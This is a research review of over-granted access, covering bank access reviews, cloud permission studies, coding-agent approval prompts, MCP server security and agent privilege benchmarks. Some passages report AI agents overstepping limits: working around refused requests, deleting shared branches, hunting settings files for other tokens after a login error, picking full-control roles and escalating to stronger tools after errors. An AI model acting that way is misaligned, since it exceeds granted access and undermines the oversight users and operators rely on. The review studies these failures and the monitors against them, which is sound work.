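Periodic reviews are meant to catch access that people forget to remove. When the researchers visited, the investment bank was finishing a review of access to every application relevant to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate financial reporting. Employees reviewed their own entitlements first, and then their managers reviewed them. The process substantially cut most people's entitlements, but it also showed how little information reviewers have.

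Each employee had hundreds of entitlements, so a manager could have thousands to review. Each application defined entitlements in its own way, and the descriptions were often unclear or missing. Some employees did not recognize the name of an application they used every day, because they knew it only as a green button on the screen. Others gave up access to one application without knowing that their work in another depended on it, and then couldn't do their jobs.

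The organization also kept changing during the review. In another group, 158 people changed jobs within a few weeks. The security team could finish only by taking a snapshot of the entitlements and updating it a few times, so some managers must have been reviewing access for jobs that people had already left.

For a manager in this position, approving is easier than removing. A manager who removes a line the employee needs will hear about it when the employee can't work, but will probably never hear about approving one that should have been removed. The harder a line is to understand, the more reason the manager has to leave it alone. The bank's auditors required enough participation, and managers who approve everything still count as participating.

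Still, the bank's employees gave up 15% of the applications they could reach in the self-review, more than the security staff had expected. The technologists thought people didn't want to worry about applications they had no use for. The researchers add that the employees knew their managers would look next and could only gain by handing something back, and that the firm had a strong culture of protecting its reputation. Even so, some business units showed little interest in the review.

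*To authorize or not authorize* (2014), an interview study by Pooya Jaferian and others, looked at access reviews. The people interviewed described the scale of the task, its technical complexity, its frequency, human error and exceptional cases. Jaferian concluded that a reviewer needs to know who the users are, what their jobs involve, what access they have, and how they got it. A typical list shows only the access. *Improving Access Review with AuthzMap*, an account by Jaferian's laboratory, LERSSE, reports that a new interface designed around these needs made reviews more efficient than two existing interfaces did in most of the scenarios tested. Efficiency is only part of the problem, because a reviewer can also get through reviews efficiently by approving everything.

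Sending out access lists more often doesn't necessarily lead to more reviews. The non-profit administrator who used end dates also sent policy makers a monthly list of who had access. Two people who regularly received such lists told Bauer and colleagues that they checked them once or twice a year, though they wanted to do so more often. Their checks occasionally turned up someone who should not have had access.

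Companies have tried to shorten the lists by using roles, so that a manager approves "branch teller" instead of 300 separate lines. One very large retail bank spent two years creating 11,000 roles for nearly 22,000 applications, and expected that reviewing them would also be a lot of work. A team at another firm estimated that the simple roles implied by the firm's existing applications would greatly outnumber its employees.

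None of these researchers measured how often reviewers approve access without reading the entry. Their interviews explain why a reasonable person might do so, but interviews are weaker evidence than watching reviewers at work and counting how often it happens.

### People who use AI agents

Users of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex make the same decision with a single click, when the agent asks for permission to run certain commands or change certain files. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests between June and August 2026. They then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

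Just under half of those 107 said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had grown less careful over time. Some interviewees gave agents blanket permission to avoid being interrupted. One complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent. Another, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, said they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it.

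These accounts match the older studies on what people notice, and they show approval becoming routine through daily use, even without annual reviews. One interviewee paid close attention to permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests started to look alike. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove inattention. Together with the interviews, though, it suggests that an approval is weak evidence that anyone considered the request.

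The practitioners reported taking more care when they saw more danger. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56% said they would never give an agent administrator rights on their machine. These are self-reports, and the volunteers may have had stronger views on permissions than most practitioners.

They also had trouble knowing what they were approving. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood the agent's behavior only partly or not at all. In the survey, 73% claimed full understanding, possibly because respondents only had to tick a box, while interviewees had to explain. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something they didn't expect. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. More than half of the survey respondents wanted finer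 control over permissions, so at least some broad grants come from tools that offer nothing narrower.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed people who use agents, so their interviews can't confirm the mechanisms that depend on a large organization. A developer who approves a command on a laptop both sets the policy and carries it out, and nobody has to tell anyone else that the task is over. The administrators who register a company's agents and assign their roles may work quite differently.

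### What carries over to software

Those administrators use much the same tools as the ones in the older studies. As Parkinson and colleagues point out, agents reach resources through access controls that organizations built for people and services. The error messages are therefore just as vague, and when a program is refused access, administrators often resort to the same trial and error. Copying access is even easier than it was at the banks, which cloned a colleague's entitlements, because an administrator can simply give a new agent an existing service account's key.

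Leftover access probably accumulates faster with software than with people because fewer events prompt anyone to remove it. When a person resigns, a well-run university closes the account based on the registrar's records. No personnel record shows that a program has finished its work. When the program's owner moves to another team, the knowledge of what it was for goes with them, and the administrator faces the same problem as the one who looked for a folder's owner and found that the owner had left.

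Access reviews also work less well for service accounts, which can't review their own access. The bank's employees volunteered to give up access because they knew roughly what they did all day and wanted to look good to their managers. Someone reviewing a service account has only the list of its permissions, and removing the wrong one may break a process that runs once a quarter, after everyone has forgotten the change.

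Excess access may also be more dangerous when an agent has it than when an employee does. Many of the banks' employees did not know what they could reach, which gave the banks some accidental protection. An agent typically receives a description of every tool available to it. An agent may also respond differently to a refusal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from a coding agent, which eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had set. Employees who share passwords also get around refusals, but many of them complain first, and complaints are the one signal that reliably gets permissions corrected. The owner loses that signal if an agent works around a refusal without reporting it.

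Organizations can adjust access more finely for software than for people. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for broad roles because nobody could issue a person new permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program could work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work and withhold the rest. This would remove the copied entitlements and the unreadable annual list, but the organization would still need to know what each task requires, and a request to fix a failing build doesn't list the files the fix will touch. When the program grants too little access, the agent gets refused, and someone with a deadline has to decide how much more to allow.

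## Measurements of granted and used permissions in cloud and business systems

Researchers measure how much unneeded access people and programs have by comparing two records that most large systems keep: a list of who may do what, and a log of what everyone did. They find that people and programs use a small share of their permissions, often under 5%. Security companies ran most of these studies, nearly all of which measured employees and ordinary software rather than AI agents.

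### How researchers count unused permissions

The researchers first list everything each identity may do. An account can get permissions from a role, a group and the settings of a single folder all at once, so they have to combine these to find out what it can actually do. They then read the activity logs for a fixed period, usually 90 days, and mark every permission that the identity used at least once. The result is the ratio

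$$\frac{\text{permissions used}}{\text{permissions granted}},$$

either for one identity or added up over all of them.

The share of granted permissions that are used depends heavily on what counts as one permission. Suppose a clerk may view and edit 1,000 invoices, and in 90 days she views 50 and edits none. If "view invoices" and "edit invoices" are one permission each, she has used one of two, or 50%. If each action on each invoice is a separate permission, she has used 50 of 2,000, or 2.5%. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but figures from one can't be compared with figures from the other.

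### The Oso and Cyera study

In March 2026 two security companies, Oso and Cyera, published a study of 2.4 million workers who held 3.6 billion permissions in business applications, or about 1,500 each. Oso sells software that limits what agents can do, and Cyera sells software that tracks and protects sensitive data. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, the workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days and touched 9% of the sensitive records they could reach. About 13% of the workers could reach regulated data, such as health and financial records, and 31% could change or delete sensitive data. In *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, adds that 13% could export sensitive data.

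The study measured people, but Oso and Cyera are concerned that agents will inherit users' unused permissions through delegated access. In a press release, *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), Oso predicts that agents "will exercise every capability available to them". The study has no data on this, and Oso says its comparison, in which an agent takes seconds to read every record it can reach, is illustrative. An agent that summarizes support tickets would normally delete them only if it made a mistake or an attacker took control of it.

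The meaning of the 4% is also unclear. Oso describes it as the share of granted permissions that workers used, but Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything, and that those workers used 17% of their permissions. If everyone held the same number of permissions, the share used would be 4% of 17%, or about 0.7%. For the overall figure to be 4%, about 24% of workers would have to be active. A few heavily used applications might account for the difference.

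A company can remove the unused permissions of people who never open the application by closing their accounts. For people who use it every day, the company has to design narrower roles, which is much more work. People presumably connect agents to applications they use, so the share of an agent's inherited access that its user was using is probably closer to the 17% for active workers than to the 4%.

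The 9% figure understates each worker's unused access, because Oso counts a record as touched once anybody has opened it. In Oso's invented example, a team of 200 people can reach 50,000 customer records, and 150 of them open 4,000 records between them, or 8%. Split evenly among those 150, that is about 27 records each, or 0.05% of what each person could reach. Neray concludes that workers have roughly ten times the access they need, but unused access may still be necessary, since a support team can't know in advance which customers will call.

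Cyera's post also applies the 31% figure to regulated data. That can't be right if only 13% of workers can access regulated data, so the figure must refer to the broader category of sensitive data, as Oso reports.

Cyera also studied how companies set up Salesforce, a widely used service for customer records. Salesforce recommends giving each user a minimal profile, which is a fixed bundle of permissions, and adding small permission sets for particular duties. Companies mostly relied on large profiles instead. Across the business applications studied, more than 80% of access came from profiles, and a quarter of users got all their permissions that way. Most organizations gave administrative access to about 5% of users, but several gave it to nearly 30%. New employees who are given a profile that has grown for years also get its leftover access, as happened with copied entitlements at the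 banks.

### Microsoft's figures for cloud systems

Microsoft had been publishing similar figures for cloud systems since its *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, although Oso and Cyera both present their study as the first of its kind. The series continued with the *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* and the *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report*. The reports cover the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and they promote a Microsoft product that finds and removes unused permissions.

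| Report | Sample | Share of permissions used | Software identities inactive for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Risk assessments at over 150 organizations | Under 5%, for more than 90% of identities | Over 40% |
| 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments | 1% overall, under 5% for software | Over 80% |
| 2024 | 209 million identities in customers' clouds, 174.3 million of them software | 2% overall, 3% for software | 40% |

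The 1% figure is still in use. Parkinson and colleagues cite it in 2026 as evidence that organizations rarely achieve least privilege.

The rise from 1% to 2% is weak evidence that companies improved. The 2023 figure came from risk assessments that Microsoft offers to companies trying out the product, while the 2024 figure came from existing customers, some of whom had been using the product to remove access. The share of inactive software identities doubled from 40% to 80% and then fell back to 40%. Microsoft says its product helped cause the fall, but the product can't explain the earlier doubling. A change in which companies were sampled could explain both.

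The percentages are so low partly because many identities hold every permission. In the 2023 report, more than half of all identities were super admins, which Microsoft defines as having every permission on every resource. The main cloud platforms offered over 40,000 permissions between them, so an identity that held them all would have to use about 400 to reach 1%, and few jobs involve that many. By the 2024 report the total had grown to 51,000. Using the same 400 would then come to 0.8%, although the identity was doing the same work and nobody had decided to give it more access.

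A super admin's low ratio of used to granted permissions therefore mostly reflects the size of the permission catalogue. The more useful finding is that more than half of identities had unrestricted access, a share that did not fall between the 2023 and 2024 reports. Software identities made up 60% of super admins in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

Permiso, another cloud security company, found that all users and roles used 5.3% of their permissions at the end of 2022, according to Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use*. Even the tools that companies had bought to find security mistakes in their clouds used only 11% of theirs.

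### GitHub workflows

GitHub workflows are scripts that build, test and publish code automatically. Like a coding agent, a workflow is a program that uses a token to work on a repository, but its steps are written in advance. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and reported that 99.8% were over-privileged.

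Koishybayev and colleagues searched each workflow's file for the field that sets its permissions, and found it in only 900. All the others relied on GitHub's default, which at that time let a workflow change the repository's code. Parkinson and colleagues cite this result alongside Microsoft's 1%, but the study did not compare permissions with activity logs, so it doesn't show which permissions the workflows used.

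Some of those workflows needed to change something in the repository. The sample was drawn from repositories where GitHub's automated account had been active, which favours workflows that make such changes. Koishybayev and colleagues describe these changes as an expected side effect. They counted write access as excessive on principle, because building and testing code should not normally change it. Their figure is strong evidence that developers rarely changed a default, but weaker evidence of what each workflow needed. Even among the 900 workflows with their own permission settings, only 62% were set to read-only access.

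*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) reports that 71.2% of workflows in a smaller sample still declared no permissions. GitHub has since changed the default for new repositories, so a missing declaration no longer always means write access.

*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) came closer to comparing the permissions workflows hold with those they use. A workflow is made up of jobs, and each job runs a series of steps, many of which use third-party code. All the steps in a job share one token, so Moazen and colleagues called a job over-privileged if at least one step did not use every permission the job had. They estimated that 46.3% of 12,915 jobs in popular repositories met this definition.

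They then picked 48 of the over-privileged jobs to run and recorded the requests that each step made. Of the 39 that ran successfully, 38 were indeed over-privileged. But in 24 of these, the only excess was permission to read things that anyone can read in a public repository, and leaving those jobs out reduces the number to 14. The same permissions would matter in a private repository, so the right count depends on which kind of repository the job runs in.

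In 42 over-privileged jobs from 20 popular repositories, an average of six steps per job had write access, but only one needed it. An attacker who compromised any of the other five could have used permissions granted for a different step.

### Recent figures on non-human identities

Veza (2025), which sells identity-security software, published newer figures on software accounts in general, which it calls machine identities. It analyzed data from large companies and found 17 machine identities for every human one. It also found that 0.01% of the machine identities controlled 80% of all cloud permissions. Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory* reports that this 0.01% was 2,188 identities, which implies a total of roughly 22 million machine identities.

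Help Net Security reports that these 2,188 identities controlled 80% of cloud resources, not 80% of permissions. The two measures differ because an identity might be able to read nearly everything and change nothing. Either way, access is so concentrated that a careful review of a small number of identities would cover most of it. An average over all 22 million would hide this concentration.

Veza's other figures use different denominators. It found that 3.8 million accounts, or 38%, had no activity for at least 90 days, which implies a total of about 10 million accounts. It also found that 78,000 former employees, or 3% of users, still had working credentials, which implies a total of 2.6 million users. The average worker held 96,000 permissions, more than 60 times as many as in the Oso and Cyera study. Workers at Veza's customers are unlikely to have 60 times as much access, so Veza probably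 counts access to each file or database separately, while Oso counts each kind of action once.

Veza also reports that the share of permissions it considers safe and compliant fell from 70% in 2024 to 55% in 2025. Most of the change came from "ungoverned" permissions, which rose from 5% to 28%. Many of these belonged to accounts that people created inside a single application, outside the company's central identity system. Companies may have created many more such accounts, or Veza may have connected its software to more of the applications that contain them.

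Tenable, which sells software for finding security weaknesses, reports in *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) that 52% of non-human identities had critical excessive permissions, compared with 37% of human identities. The data came from cloud systems Tenable observed between April and October 2025. A Tenable marketing manager later told Information Security Buzz that 52% of *organizations* had such identities. That is a very different claim, because a company with 1,000 software accounts would count even if only one had too much access.

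On Amazon's cloud, a program gets its permissions by taking on a role. Tenable found that 70% of the roles for agents in Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications, were inactive, as were 73% of the roles in SageMaker, its machine-learning service. Some may be left over from pilot projects. Inactive roles don't show that working agents have too much access, but the roles still carry permissions that an attacker could use. Tenable also found that 18% of organizations had over-privileged roles that Amazon's AI services could take on.

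### What the ratio leaves out

A program that uses a larger share of its permissions can still be more dangerous in an attacker's hands. Suppose a reporting program uses 8 of its 200 permissions, or 4%, and can only read price lists. A billing program uses 8 of its 40 permissions, or 20%, and can delete the customer database and its backups. An attacker would much rather control the billing program, even though it scores five times better by this measure. The company could raise the reporting program's score to 20% by removing 160 unused permissions, without becoming noticeably safer.

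Microsoft tries to correct for this with a "permission creep index". In 2021, Microsoft said the index depends on how many high-risk permissions an identity leaves unused and how many resources it can reach. The billing program would probably score worse than the reporting program, as it should. But Microsoft classes about half of all cloud permissions as high-risk, so the index may do little to distinguish permission to delete a customer database from less dangerous permissions.

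The length of the observation period also affects the result. Suppose the billing program archives old accounts once a year. A 90-day window chosen at random has about a 75% chance of missing that day, which would make the permission to archive look unused. A 90-day window can even miss a quarterly job. If the job runs on 1 July and 1 October, a window from 2 July to 29 September includes neither run. A longer window would include these jobs, but it would also count a permission as used if the program needed it once, eleven months ago, and will never need it again.

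Some permissions are needed only in certain circumstances. Moazen and colleagues give the example of a workflow component that opens a pull request, or proposed change, only if the job has modified files. If someone removed that permission because a run hadn't used it, the next run that modified a file would fail. Permission to restore a backup can also go unused for years and still be necessary. Cyera writes that companies can revoke access that nobody uses "without anyone noticing", but this is true only of access that nobody will need later.

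Whether an agent has used a permission doesn't establish whether the permission is necessary. An agent that deletes the wrong folder has used its permission to delete, which raises its ratio of used to granted permissions. The ratio rises further if an attacker hijacks the agent and tries everything it can do. The ratio also doesn't measure the excess access an agent has during each task, since an agent can score 100% by using every permission just once in the measurement window.

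### Samples drawn from customers

Apart from the GitHub studies, all these figures come from companies that sell ways to find or remove excess access. The companies chose what to count and which results to headline, and a low percentage of permissions used helps them sell their products. Neray writes that he had wanted such figures for years so that Oso could show customers how much excess access they had.

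The samples consist mainly of the vendors' customers, who may have more or less excess access than the average company. In Oso's press release, Neray argues that the results are conservative because customers already invest in security, and that the average company is "almost certainly worse". But a company may also become a customer because it has discovered a serious problem, or because it is large and its systems are complicated, and such customers would have more excess access than average. Nobody has measured a random sample of companies to find out which effect is larger.

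Sampling bias is unlikely to overturn the finding that excess access is common, however. If vendors' customers employ a tenth of all workers, and those workers use 4% of their permissions, everyone else would have to use about 55% for the overall average to reach even half. People in similar jobs seem unlikely to differ that much depending on which security products their employer buys. But the samples are not good enough to show whether a typical company uses 2% or 10% of its permissions, or whether the figure is improving.

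### What the logs cannot explain

Usage logs do not record why someone granted access. Oso writes that organizations intentionally give workers broad access to avoid blocking their work. The interviews at banks and other companies partly support this, but Oso's data would look the same if managers had copied a colleague's role, accepted a default, or forgotten to remove old access. The GitHub file search comes closest to identifying a cause, because it shows that almost all developers had left the default in place. It doesn't show whether they were unaware of the setting or knew about it and didn't think it was worth changing.

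A study could learn more by recording when each permission was granted and when it was last used. Suppose an employee received two permissions two years ago. She has never used the first, so it was probably excessive from the start. She used the second every week until she changed jobs in March, so it is left over from her old job. A 90-day count in September would record both as unused, although they call for different remedies.

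## Measurements of permissions in deployed agents

Nobody appears to have compared the permissions agents are granted with the ones they use across many companies, as the cloud studies did for employees and ordinary software. The direct evidence comes mainly from coding agents, whose makers can see how users answer permission requests, and from the public code of the MCP servers that agents call. Most of this evidence concerns individual developers.

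### Approval prompts

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user before every file change and every shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system). These requests came too often for anyone to start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the rate was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

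A high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't paying attention, since most requests may be harmless. To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

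The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving. A developer whose real database was at risk would probably refuse more often than 13.6% of the time. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session, so they don't explain the fall in refusals from 17% to 5%. Habit is the likelier explanation, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that people at Cursor, which makes another coding agent, also stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

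Users pay attention to some of what an agent shows them, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They reject 3% of its permission requests, but the two rates measure different judgments because a user may reject a plan for being badly designed rather than dangerous.

Many other agent applications run tools without asking the user for approval. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect a language model to MCP servers, each with at least 10 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). Only 37.2% stopped for approval before running a tool. By comparison, 77.2% let the user turn servers or tools on and off, and 90.8% kept a log, which can help someone investigate a deleted folder but doesn't prevent the deletion. One of the applications, NextChat, records the model's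 request but passes it straight to the tool without asking for approval.

### Saved rules and skipped checks

Claude Code users can avoid repeated prompts by saving an approval as a rule in a settings file. UpGuard, which sells cyber-risk management, published the main count of such rules in public files, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026). UpGuard explains that a rule covering only the exact command would rarely save the user a click, so Claude Code may propose one that covers the command with any arguments. A developer who wanted to run one Python script can end up allowing every Python script. Since a Python script can delete files, read stored passwords or contact other computers, the rule is nearly as broad as permission to run any command.

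UpGuard collected 18,470 different Claude configuration files from public GitHub repositories and treated each line as a permission. It reported that one in five developers let agents take high-risk actions without oversight. This seems to refer to deleting files, since TechIntelPro's *UpGuard* (2026) reports that 20% of the configurations allowed unrestricted deletion. BriefGlance's *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Coding Tools Unrestricted Access* adds that 14.5% let agents run any Python code and 14.4% let them run any JavaScript code through Node.js. These are percentages of files rather than developers, and one developer may have published several. The sample also leaves out most of the files in which people save personal approvals, because developers don't usually publish their local settings.

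Anthropic can see more of its users' settings, and it found broader access. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule for shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules for languages such as Python that have the same effect. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule, so the share of all users with an extremely broad rule could be 48%, which is nearly everyone who wrote one, or about 24%. Even the lower figure is well above UpGuard's 14.5%. Some of the difference may be due to timing, because UpGuard published in February and the share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

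A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks altogether, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from checking each step in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in later can work for a badly written function, but it can't undo the exposure of a secret that the agent has already posted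 online.

The rise may have causes other than carelessness. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's text, notes that users start with manual approval and that some may be adjusting the product to their preferences. People who found that the agent kept making mistakes may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

An agent with a blanket permission rule can still have limited access. The settings in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) let the agent run any shell command and edit any file, which a count like UpGuard's would presumably flag. But they also run it in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and block web tools and the folders that usually hold login keys. The sandbox matters most, because blocking named download programs would not stop a Python script from fetching a page.

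Settings files can also leak credentials. IT Brief UK reports that 428 of about 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, contained a local Claude settings file, probably published by accident. Thirty-three of those files included credentials such as GitHub tokens, and some held passwords embedded in commands.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic responded by having a language model do most of the approving. In auto mode, introduced in March 2026, the agent can read files and edit the current project without a check. A second model, the classifier, reviews everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't sway its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks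 in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August, but companies on enterprise plans still had to opt in.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers. An earlier test used 52 real cases in which an agent at Anthropic had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes systems.

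Anthropic examined sessions from actual use that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Auto mode suspends the broadest saved rules, such as permission to run any Python code, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. It makes excess access less dangerous while leaving the agent's credentials as broad as before, so the protection depends on the classifier blocking calls the agent shouldn't make.

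### What MCP servers can reach

The MCP servers that agents call have their own permissions. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions instead of only retrieving information.

*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the code of 2,562 servers listed on MCP Market, a public directory. A program searched the code, without running it, for calls to four kinds of resource. It found network calls in 1,438 servers (56%), system calls such as starting another program in 1,237 (48%), file calls in 613 (24%), and low-level memory calls in 25 (1%).

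Li and colleagues conclude that servers frequently have excessive privileges, but they did not measure excess, which would have required comparing each call with the server's purpose. A weather server, for example, has to use the network, and a server that manages code has to run programs.

Their count also misses access that a server has but never uses. They point out that a server on a user's own computer typically runs with few restrictions and inherits broad powers from the user. A server whose code never opens a file adds nothing to the 613, but an attacker who takes control of it may be able to open all of the user's files.

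Li and colleagues also report that less popular servers make more dangerous calls, citing a total of 1,837 calls for servers with 10 stars or fewer. But the totals in that table add up to 2,562, the number of servers in the study, so they must be counts of servers, not calls. That row is the largest because most servers have 10 stars or fewer. Dividing by the number of servers in each row reverses the result.

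| GitHub stars | Servers | Share with system calls | Share with file calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 68% | 52% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 91% | 62% |
| Over 10,000 | 10 | 100% | 90% |

Popular servers are probably larger programs, which are more likely to contain at least one call of each kind. The table gives a company no reason to assume that a popular server needs less access, though it doesn't show that popular servers are less safe.

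Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, gathered a much larger collection of 113,927 servers, of which 64,611 were unique. They used a team of AI agents to install each one and to diagnose and repair any failures. More than 37,288 ran well enough to test. Existing security scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results.

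The 96.89% therefore can't serve as a measure of risk. Half or more of the servers could still be risky, because one server can trigger several alerts and only one has to be right. The figure also doesn't measure excess access, since a server can contain a security flaw while having only the permissions it needs.

*My Credentials, Please* (2026) comes closer to measuring unneeded access. Its software, MCP-FSD, uses a tool's description and settings to work out which files the tool should need, then runs the tool and checks whether it returns anything else. For instance, a tool that shows changes in a code project should read only that project's folder. If it returns the contents of a planted file from elsewhere on the computer, it has more access than its stated purpose requires. However, a vague description such as "manages files" makes almost any access look justified.

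### Who can use a server's access

Some MCP servers accept calls from anyone who finds them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 possible servers, then confirmed that 7,973 were live by sending each one the message that opens an MCP connection. Of these, about 41% offered their tools without authentication, 29% accepted a fixed token or key, and 30% used OAuth.

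Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. The 41% therefore greatly overstates how many servers leave real data open. But one server in the sample was a company's internal customer database, which exposed more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of the 414 servers it tested (92%) did not use OAuth, compared with about 70% for Zhou and colleagues. Some of these servers required a token instead, but several of the tokens were empty or easy to guess. The paper also found 687 tools for running operating-system commands without a credential in a pool of 640 servers. One server can have several such tools, so the number of affected servers may be much lower.

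According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), many servers check authorization once and then store the credential. They tie the approval to the server and the resource, not to the caller. A user who approves one agent's access to a database may therefore have given standing access to every other agent that can reach the server.

### Agents inside an AI company

AI companies seem to have published little about what their own agents can access, but Anthropic has described incidents from its log that reveal some of what its agents can reach. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. After getting a login error, one agent searched settings files for other tokens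 it could use.

Anthropic later described actions that auto mode had stopped. In one case, an agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, an agent that was asked to set up read-only billing access chose a role with full control of the cloud account. These agents were evidently working close to important systems, but their attempts don't prove that they had the permissions to succeed.

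Anthropic makes auto mode the default for all its internal use of Claude Code, the employee sets the task, and the classifier allows or blocks individual actions. Neither article explains who decides which credentials and systems an agent can access, or whether anyone reviews that access later.

### Friction and organizational pressure

Like the cloud usage logs, most of these measurements show broad access but not why anyone granted it. The experiment with testers suggests that repeated prompts alone can make people less careful, because the testers weren't launching a product or trying to impress a team. They may, however, have wanted to finish quickly.

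Most of the evidence from companies comes from customer stories that Anthropic chose to publish. Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees so that the company no longer depended on manually maintained lists of allowed commands. Both stories describe friction, and neither mentions the causes that the economic models emphasize, such as rewards for speed or a team leaving the risk to somebody else.

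Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests. If auto mode caused the increase, employers have a strong reason to want fewer interruptions. But developers who already produce more code may be the first to adopt the feature.

Company deployments are the hardest for outsiders to observe. Zhou and colleagues started with 1,118 servers and could fully test the login process of 119. They excluded 316 because of strict enterprise access controls. All 119 tested servers had at least one authentication flaw, but the excluded servers may well have been better protected. Companies can also impose settings that individual developers would not choose. But a hobbyist who turns off every check may be risking one laptop, while a company's agent with much narrower rules may still be able to reach every customer's records.

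## Experiments on choosing and narrowing an agent's permissions

Narrow access is difficult mainly because somebody has to work out what each task needs, and a mistake stops the work. If a program could do this easily and accurately, teams would have much less reason to grant broad access. Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should judge such programs by the attacks they stop, how often they block something the task needs, and how much they burden the user. Most experiments so far measure only one or two of these.

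### Agents that pick a stronger tool than they need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when they already have more access than a task requires. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios, each with one task and six tools. All six tools can do the job, but three have more privilege than the task needs. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. It can use the ordinary personnel tools, which validate and log the change, or write directly to the database and skip those checks.

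The weaker tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a stronger tool before trying all three weaker ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 11 are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

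Most of the escalation followed errors. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 scenarios. In 13 it switched to a stronger tool after a single weaker one had failed, and in 35 it switched after two had failed. The errors had nothing to do with permissions. The administrators who widened access until an error message went away behaved in much the same way. Removing only unused permissions would miss this excess, because the agent uses the stronger tool.

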